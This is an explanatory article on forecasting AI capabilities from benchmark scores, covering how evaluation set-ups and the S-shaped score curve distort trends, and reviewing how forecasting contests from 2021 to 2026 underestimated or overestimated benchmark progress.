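# Forecasting AI progress with unreliable and short-lived benchmarks

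## What benchmark scores show and what forecasters need from them

AI forecasting is the practice of predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Most such predictions start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or faults in a computer program that the model has to repair. A forecaster collects the scores of successive models, plots them against release dates and extends the line. Whether the line means anything depends on what the scores measure, and on whether a gain of ten points this year is the same amount of progress as a gain of ten points last year. (Usually it is not.)

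The first benchmarks were programs that computer buyers in the 1960s ran on several machines to decide which one to purchase. From the mid-1980s IBM and DARPA, the research agency of the US military, introduced similar contests in speech recognition and machine translation, in which competitors trained their systems on shared data and a referee scored the results. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace this history and define a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. They object to treating any such dataset as a measure of general ability, because every dataset is a finite and fairly arbitrary selection of tasks. Forecasters need a measure of how fast the best systems are improving, which the early contests never had to supply.

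### How a score comes about

To produce a score, an evaluator writes a prompt, the text that gives the model its task, and chooses sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. Tasks with many steps also need a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The model attempts each task once or several times, a scoring rule marks the attempts, and the evaluator averages the marks into a percentage.

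Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that these choices affect scores by very different amounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, tried different prompts and sampling settings for one open model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much, so the settings may have made no difference. Scaffolds matter far more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The software connection to the model can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

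Evaluators also have to choose how to score the answers. A short program can extract the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and software tests can check whether a repaired program works. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, and which model they choose can noticeably change the score.

A benchmark score also depends on the number of attempts. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. Extra runs helped less and less, and the total levelled off below 50%. Pooling all the runs Epoch had on file, across all models, raised the total to 57%. "The score on FrontierMath" could therefore mean the share of problems that one model solves on a typical try or the share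 that some model has solved at least once, and a forecast of one does not apply to the other.

A trend line through scores from different laboratories may partly reflect better scaffolds and more attempts. That is a problem if the forecast is about the models alone, but in a forecast of what people will be able to do with AI, better scaffolds are part of the progress.

### From ability to score

Even with a perfectly consistent set-up, scores do not rise in step with ability. On a test that is much too hard, a weak model and a slightly less weak one both score about zero. On a test that is much too easy, two strong models both score close to 100%. Only between these extremes does extra ability show up as extra points, so a graph of score against ability has the shape of a stretched S. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe it with the logistic curve:

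score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The number a sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is steeper when the test's tasks are closer in difficulty.

If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. A model scores 95% at three units above the difficulty and 98% at four. The same one-unit gain in ability therefore adds 23 points in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top.

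Converting scores to log-odds removes the distortion. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 and a score of 95% means odds of about 20. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and under the logistic curve they equal a(C − D). With a = 1, the four scores above have log-odds of 0, 1, 3 and 4, so equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds. Unlike percentages, log-odds also have no upper limit.

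The following table applies the formula to an imaginary series of models that improve by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | C − D (equal to the log-odds) | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 95% | 7 |
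| 7 | 4 | 55 | 98% | 3 |

The scores rose slowly at first, quickly around years 3 and 4, and then slowly again, but the models' actual progress did not follow this pattern.

Educational testers encountered this problem long before AI researchers did. Bezruczko (2004), in *Raw Score Nonlinearity Obscures Growth*, examined 25,000 records of Chicago preschool children whose teachers rated them on a 65-item checklist in September and again in June. A 10-point gain corresponded to anything from 0.7 to 4 units of log-odds, depending on the child's starting score, and was much larger in log-odds for children who were already near the top.

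Measurement is also less precise at the flat ends of the curve. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A hypothetical score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The second margin is about five times as wide because the curve is about a fifth as steep there. This calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. According to the essay, they are usually less noisy near the ends, so the true difference in precision is probably smaller. The margin is still wider at high scores, which is a problem for forecasters because the newest models tend to score near the top of established tests.

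The logistic curve is a simplification. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25%, not zero, and errors in the answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%. The formula also reduces a model's ability to one number, although a model may be strong at programming and weak at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues accept this for simplicity.

### Rankings and equal steps

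The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. An ordinal scale only ranks. A leaderboard is ordinal because it places model A above model B but doesn't show how far apart they are, and any other scores that kept the same order would work equally well. An interval scale has equal steps, so a rise from 1 to 2 is as large as a rise from 3 to 4. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example. Its zero point and unit size are arbitrary, but differences between temperatures can be compared.

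Benchmarks have been most dependable for ranking models. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) cites ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that dominated the 2010s. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset of the same size, retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, and found the same ranking. Accuracy figures do not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets. For language models, rankings have also become less reliable. One model may have trained on more material resembling the test than another, and on some popular benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders.

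A ranking is enough to identify the best model today, but it can't show how fast models are improving because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between them. It also can't show whether progress is accelerating, because that requires comparing those gaps.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses chess to warn against careless claims about the pace of AI. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. In the table above, the log-odds also rise linearly while the odds multiply by 2.7 every year. Similarly, language models have advanced roughly linearly on the scale of Ho and colleagues and exponentially in time horizon, the time humans take to do tasks that a model is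 predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

The choice of scale can determine whether a gap in test scores appears to grow. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) studied the reading scores of American children from the start of school to third grade. On the published scale, the gap between Black and white pupils widened. Bond and Lang then rescaled the scores without changing their order. Some versions showed no widening, and others showed twice as much as the published scale. The third-grade gap stayed between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations, but the change since kindergarten ranged from 0 to 0.6. The choice of scale therefore affected measured growth far more than the gap at one date, which matters for AI forecasters because they want to measure growth.

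Log-odds are a reasonable scale, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a disagreement among testing specialists about what its steps mean. Some hold that the steps have a real meaning because they can be stated as odds. Others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the estimated abilities yields an equally valid model, so the logistic scale is merely convenient. The sceptics seem right that test data alone cannot show the steps to be equal in any deeper sense. Forecasters can still use log-odds if they name the scale in their claims, as in "progress in log-odds has doubled its pace". Without a scale, as in "AI progress has doubled its pace", later data can neither support nor refute the claim.

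Evidence that the logistic approach recovers a stable order is easier to find. *Messier* (2026) fits a version of the curve, known as the Rasch model, to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its ordering of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models, so this result doesn't show whether the approach also captures the speed of progress.

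Looking at many benchmarks at once does not solve the problem by itself. If models master three well-known tests within six months, progress may have accelerated, or it may have been steady and the tests about equally hard. Ho and colleagues point out that an observer with ordinary benchmark scores cannot tell these cases apart without knowing how steep each test's curve is and how difficult the tests are relative to one another.

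### Forecasts and their resolution

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a question, for example 70% to yes and 30% to no. For a date or a quantity, the forecaster spreads the probability over a range of values. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, participants can enter any probability from 0.1% to 99.9% on a yes-or-no question.

Every question also needs a resolution, meaning a rule for deciding how the question turned out and the application of that rule. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant who is given the question should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will AI be as good as a professional mathematician in 2028?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "as good as" means. "Will any model score at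 least 80% on benchmark X before 1 January 2029, according to the results page of organisation Y?" comes much closer to passing, though a careful author would also specify which scaffolds count and how many attempts the model may have. Benchmarks attract forecasters partly because they turn a vague question into one that somebody can settle. The guidelines also recommend considering what should happen if the named source stops publishing, which is a real danger when a benchmark goes out of use.

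After a question resolves, a scoring rule grades the forecast. The log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 99% earns −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it does not. Raising the forecast to 99.9% gains less than 0.01 if the event happens but lowers the score to −6.9 if it does not, so the rule penalizes false certainty heavily. The rule is "proper", meaning forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of showing a six can expect an average score of −0.45 for saying so and −0.54 for saying 5%. One result reveals little about a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five, so judging skill takes many resolved questions.

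### The test that does not exist yet

Suppose the best models gain two units of ability a year on the scale used above, with a = 1, and now score 50% on the most respected test in some field. A forecaster who extends the trend will expect 98% in two years. The forecast may well be right, but it will be nearly useless because the test will by then have reached saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models and their scores have little room to rise.

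In two years, the informative test will be one on which the best models of that time score about 50%, so it has to be four units harder than the present one. Today's best models would score under 2% on it, and those of a year ago about 0.2%. Even if the test were ready, which it often isn't, there would be hardly any trend to extend. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a member of its benchmarking team recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a test on which models started at zero. Now it takes more cleverness, and the makers sometimes misjudge which tasks models still can't do. Forecasters have a well-measured trend on a test that will soon stop being useful, and to forecast two years ahead they may have to predict scores on questions that nobody has written yet.

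## How past forecasts fared and why many were too low

Since 2021, several organisations have collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores and later compared them with the results. Most of the forecasts were too low, some by a very wide margin. The few that were too high are useful for judging the usual explanations for why AI progress surprises people.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score an AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both their central estimates and how much probability they had given the actual result.

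Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's research group had published that year, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other two dealt with images. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests robustness, meaning how well an image classifier performs on pictures slightly altered to fool it.

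MATH looked especially hard. The best model solved about 7% of the problems, while computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. According to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose only very slowly as models grew. They concluded that real progress would take new algorithms as well as larger models. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

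For June 2022, the forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best models scored 50.3% and about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecast distributions, and the forecasters had considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on video, but somewhat slower on robustness.

The size of the MATH miss was partly due to chance. Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss.

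Neither excuse applies to a second forecast that Steinhardt bought. He paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had given any higher score only about a one-in-four chance. Steinhardt had thought Hypermind's MATH forecasts too bold, and suspected that most machine-learning researchers expected even less. This is hard to check because the researchers had not written down their predictions.

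Some forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters, who had a month longer, were about right on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses such differences between groups to judge whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. With only two questions, though, the ranking could easily be due to luck.

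Steinhardt also checked whether his reasons had been right. For MATH, he had listed several possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and guessed that some would happen, and most did. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and had not considered that the next record-holder might train on less specialised mathematical text than Minerva, which it did.

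### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The questions covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025.

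The table below gives the probabilities each group assigned to what actually happened on the four AI questions, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for high-school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

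| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Under the log score, a forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens scores −3.8. The experts' forecast of 8.6% was also wrong, but it scores better, at −2.5, because it was less confident.

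The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, which suggests that their low AI forecasts did not come from general pessimism about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

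Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians did not beat trend extension. Many of the questions favored simple algorithms because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The comparison also pools all subjects, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI scores.

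The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so the short-range results don't show which long-range estimates to trust.

### How surprising was the Olympiad gold?

The Olympiad was the largest miss in the table, but it may have revealed little about new abilities. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues this based on the difficulty of that year's six problems. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five, just enough for gold. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale on which 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth, which neither model solved, 50.

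AI systems could already solve problems in the lower range. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the International Olympiad in 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the 2025 contest, solved that year's problem rated 25 when testers let it make many attempts and choose among them. Since the sixth problem was far harder than anything AI had solved, the contest gave AI systems almost no chance to show ability between these levels. The experimental models' improvement was in reliability. They could submit only one answer per problem, and all five of their proofs were free of logical gaps.

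This argument is convincing about what an informed observer could learn in July 2025. It is much less convincing when applied to the forecasters of 2022. Epoch AI considers the abilities in question already familiar by spring 2025, but most of those forecasters had not expected them to exist by then.

The 2025 Olympiad does show how much a yes-or-no forecast can depend on luck. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and 2025 had only one. With a second hard problem, the models might well have missed gold, and the 2.3% forecast would have looked sensible. It probably wouldn't have looked sensible for long, however. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the next Olympiad, in July 2026.

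### Benchmarks and other measures

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the crowd's forecasts on them for bias. For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the true value fell. These percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the forecasts are unbiased, and bunch near the top if the forecasts tend to be too low.

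Across all the questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread. But Prieto also separated the questions by type and found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts for economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

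Prieto is rightly wary of concluding that AI improves unexpectedly fast on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend largely on conference deadlines. The crowd also performed poorly overall. On a scale where a forecast made in complete ignorance scores 0, it averaged 0.7 on these questions, compared with 2.2 on all comparable Metaculus questions.

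Surveys of researchers give a rougher picture because they cover broad milestones instead of scores. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach many such milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 forecasts were fairly accurate overall, though progress came earlier than expected in language and programming and later in games and robotics. The 2022 forecasts were less accurate. For example, the experts thought AI was years from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do so when it appeared a few months later.

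### The survey for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey in late 2024 and early 2025 in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. They were an unusual group because most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Three benchmarks had a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

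| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

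The median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. A RE-Bench score of 1 means that the model matched a solution by human experts, not that it scored 1%. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when its analysts believed the outcome was 66.3%, but the corrected figure is 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

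The forecasters' uncertainty about the five benchmarks was also reasonable. Some forecasters gave 80% intervals, ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the result, and between 70% and 87% of these did contain it. Only 58% of the intervals for AI companies' revenue did. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, but correcting it would have closed only a small part of the gap. Forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

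The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate only because two groups erred in opposite directions. The median forecast before o3's announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The test was also less exact than a figure like 40.7% suggests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

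The final RE-Bench score came from a single model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and other strong models might have done better. Some forecasters predicted scores above 1.82, the highest average the benchmark's designers thought possible, apparently because they had not checked the limit.

A few well-known forecasters did well overall but overestimated progress on benchmarks. Cotra finished third, and Planned Obsolescence reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but predicted revenue of only $17 billion. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did worst on questions where they had overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

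### Forecasts for 2026

The forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low again, at least for software. In January, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, would report by the end of the year. The record was just under five hours. Time horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied almost 20 hours by December. Because growth might recently have sped up, Cotra set the median higher, at 24 hours, and gave only a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed about 40 hours.

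In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Her original forecast had not yet failed, and METR's uncertainty range for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours because the tests contained so few long tasks. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and ten months of the year remained.

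A broader panel made a similar mistake in spring. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest *80%* time horizon at the end of 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' median would be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

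A forecaster who extends a trend still has to choose which part of it to extend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, though that figure is for the 50% horizon. At that pace, 1.5 hours would grow to nearly 8 over the same period. The post also describes two successive rounds of models that exceeded its author's expectations.

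Not every forecast for 2026 was too low. Cotra predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would rise from 154 to 169 by December. In Epoch AI's data, the best model released by early August, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, almost exactly on a straight line between those two values. Cotra made this forecast on the same day as the time-horizon forecast, which soon looked obsolete.

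In August Cotra also reviewed ten predictions about specific tasks. The AI systems' perfect scores at the Olympiad had settled one of them, and a model had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might. Progress was well ahead of expectations in mathematics and roughly on schedule in video, while planning a wedding remained far off. Overall, Planned Obsolescence estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, though this is the forecaster's informal estimate. She also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

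### Straight lines on a bounded scale

One popular explanation for low forecasts is mathematical. People extend percentages in a straight line, although scores on a test follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose the best model scores 7% one year and 20% the next. A straight line adds another 13 points and predicts 33%. To extend the trend in log-odds instead:

1. Convert the scores. The log-odds of 7% are ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.59, and those of 20% are ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39.
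2. Add the same gain again. The gain was 1.20, so the next value is −0.19.
3. Convert back. 1/(1 + exp(0.19)) is about 45%.

Near the top of the scale, the bias reverses and a straight line forecasts too high. After scores of 80% and 90%, it predicts 100% and then an impossible 110%. In log-odds, those scores are 1.39 and 2.20, so the next value is 3.01, which converts to 95%. For a rising score, the two methods give the same next forecast only when the latest score is 50%. The straight-line forecast is lower than the log-odds forecast when the latest score is below 50%, and higher when it is above.

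The bias is real, but it may not have caused the misses. If it did, they should mostly disappear when forecasts and outcomes are both expressed in log-odds. The table shows both in log-odds, using the scores after o3 as the starting point where there are two.

| Benchmark and year | Forecast gain in points | Actual gain in points | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
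| MATH, 2022 | 6 | 43 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU, 2022 | 13 | 24 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 27 | 47 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 36 | 48 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 16 | 17 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 16 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Forecasters misjudged how much progress there would be, whether it is measured in points or in log-odds. On MATH the actual gain was about seven times the forecast in points and about four times in log-odds, so the choice of scale explains only part of that miss. On MMLU and Cybench the actual gain was nearly twice the forecast on either scale, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high on both. There is also no good evidence that many forecasters extrapolated in a straight line. Some respondents to the 2025 survey cited the S-curve as a reason to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified, and their forecasts were too high.

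Extrapolating in log-odds is also unreliable when the trend consists of one jump. A forecaster in July 2022 who extended the previous year's MATH gain would have predicted about 93% for 2023, whether in log-odds or in a straight line. The outcome was 69.6%. Steinhardt did much better by considering where improvements might come from. On MMLU, log-odds did better in the same exercise, predicting 85% where a straight line predicted 92%. The outcome was 86.4%. One success and one failure are not enough to recommend the method, but they suggest using it together with other evidence.

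### "This test is hard"

Another explanation is that forecasters judge how hard a test seems and neglect how fast scores are rising. The best evidence comes from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found that some had pointed to the difficulty of the tasks without extending the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would not publish high scores, to avoid scrutiny. But the 82% score that resolved the forecasting question came from Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, as a note by Planned Obsolescence shows. These explanations are direct evidence of how some people reasoned, but they come from a small share of forecasters and concern one benchmark.

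Judging a benchmark by its difficulty can also make forecasts too high. The forecaster who wrote Epoch AI's analysis had expected FrontierMath scores clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and had considered 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems would score around 75%. The actual score was about 41%. The labels described difficulty for humans, which differed from difficulty for models. Models could also guess the answers to some problems from an informal argument.

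Neglect of trends over time doesn't explain the low MATH forecasts well, because the benchmark was only months old when the contest began and there was hardly any trend to neglect. Its creators did examine how accuracy changed with model size, and that trend suggested slow progress. They were right that improvement would need new methods, but these came surprisingly soon.

### New methods

New training and prompting methods have the strongest evidence as a cause of particular surprises. The models that set the early MATH scores had not used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Minerva did, and it had additional training on a large body of mathematical text. It also generated many solutions and took the most common answer. These changes, together with a larger model, raised the record from 7% to 50%. (Researchers dispute whether such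 sudden gains reflect sudden new abilities or the way tests are scored.)

The next big change was the reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The announcement of o3 that December created something close to an experiment on forecasters, because people answered the same FrontierMath question before and after it. The earlier group's median forecast was well below the eventual outcome because they didn't know about o3. The later group's median was somewhat above it, apparently because they overreacted to the announcement.

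Broader data point the same way but are harder to interpret. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Part of that difference may be due to developers moving their best efforts to reasoning models. The timing also doesn't match exactly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the acceleration of the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The estimated change in METR's time horizons came in October 2024.

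New methods explain individual jumps in benchmark scores better than they explain why forecasts were persistently too low. Forecasters know that researchers will invent new methods, and can allow for this by widening their distributions and shifting them upwards. When Steinhardt reviewed his MATH forecast, he found that he had thought of most of the improvements but had expected fewer of them to arrive, a mistake that may be typical.

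### Developers who aim at the test

Once a benchmark becomes famous, developers try to do well on it. They may train models on similar problems or build a scaffold that suits its tasks. Scores could then rise faster than general ability, and a forecaster who considers only general ability would predict scores that are too low.

The idea that many forecasts were too low because developers target benchmarks is mostly conjecture. It would fit Prieto's finding that the Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures, although weaknesses in those other measures could explain the finding equally well. SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example of a test that developers target. Anthropic often leads its model announcements with it, and some people in the industry have the job of raising scores on it. But forecasters knew this, cited it as a reason for high forecasts,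 and ended up too high. Their forecasts for Cybench, which had no such reputation, were 20 points too low. Targeting tests may well raise scores, but these two cases don't suggest that it explains why forecasts were too low.

### Starting from old information

There is fairly good evidence that several forecasts were low partly because forecasters started from outdated scores. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, but many of them apparently didn't know. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stage. The experts' early forecasts were higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva's result.

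Hypermind's second MMLU forecast had a similar flaw. Its median for June 2023 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt pointed out beforehand that combining two existing models would give about 74%. The year-ahead forecast was therefore lower than what seemed possible without any new model.

Forecasters may also have underestimated how much money developers would spend. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 Planned Obsolescence expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025, and argued that such rapid spending growth would probably bring another leap in ability. Nobody has worked out how much underestimating spending contributed to the error in the benchmark forecasts.

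### Have forecasters improved?

The forecasts for 2025 were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. The simplest possible explanation is that they covered a shorter period, but the evidence for this is mixed. Respondents to the 2025 survey looked one year ahead, while the tournament participants looked about two to three years ahead. However, the most dramatic miss of all, in the Hypermind contest, was over just ten months. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy between questions that closed less than a year before resolution and those that closed about two years before. The length of the period may still matter for longer forecasts, which the Metaculus data barely covers.

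Steinhardt's two rounds are a cleaner comparison because the range stayed nearly the same. In 2021 he thought even Hypermind's low forecasts for MATH were too high, and a year later his own distributions were about right. He seems to have learned from the first round, but the evidence covers only one person and two benchmarks, and progress on MATH was also much slower in the second year, at 0.8 units of log-odds compared with 2.6.

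The 2025 respondents also followed AI closely, unlike many of the generalists in the earlier contests. Knowing the current scores may have helped them more than expecting rapid progress did. Epoch AI found no significant difference in benchmark accuracy between those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later.

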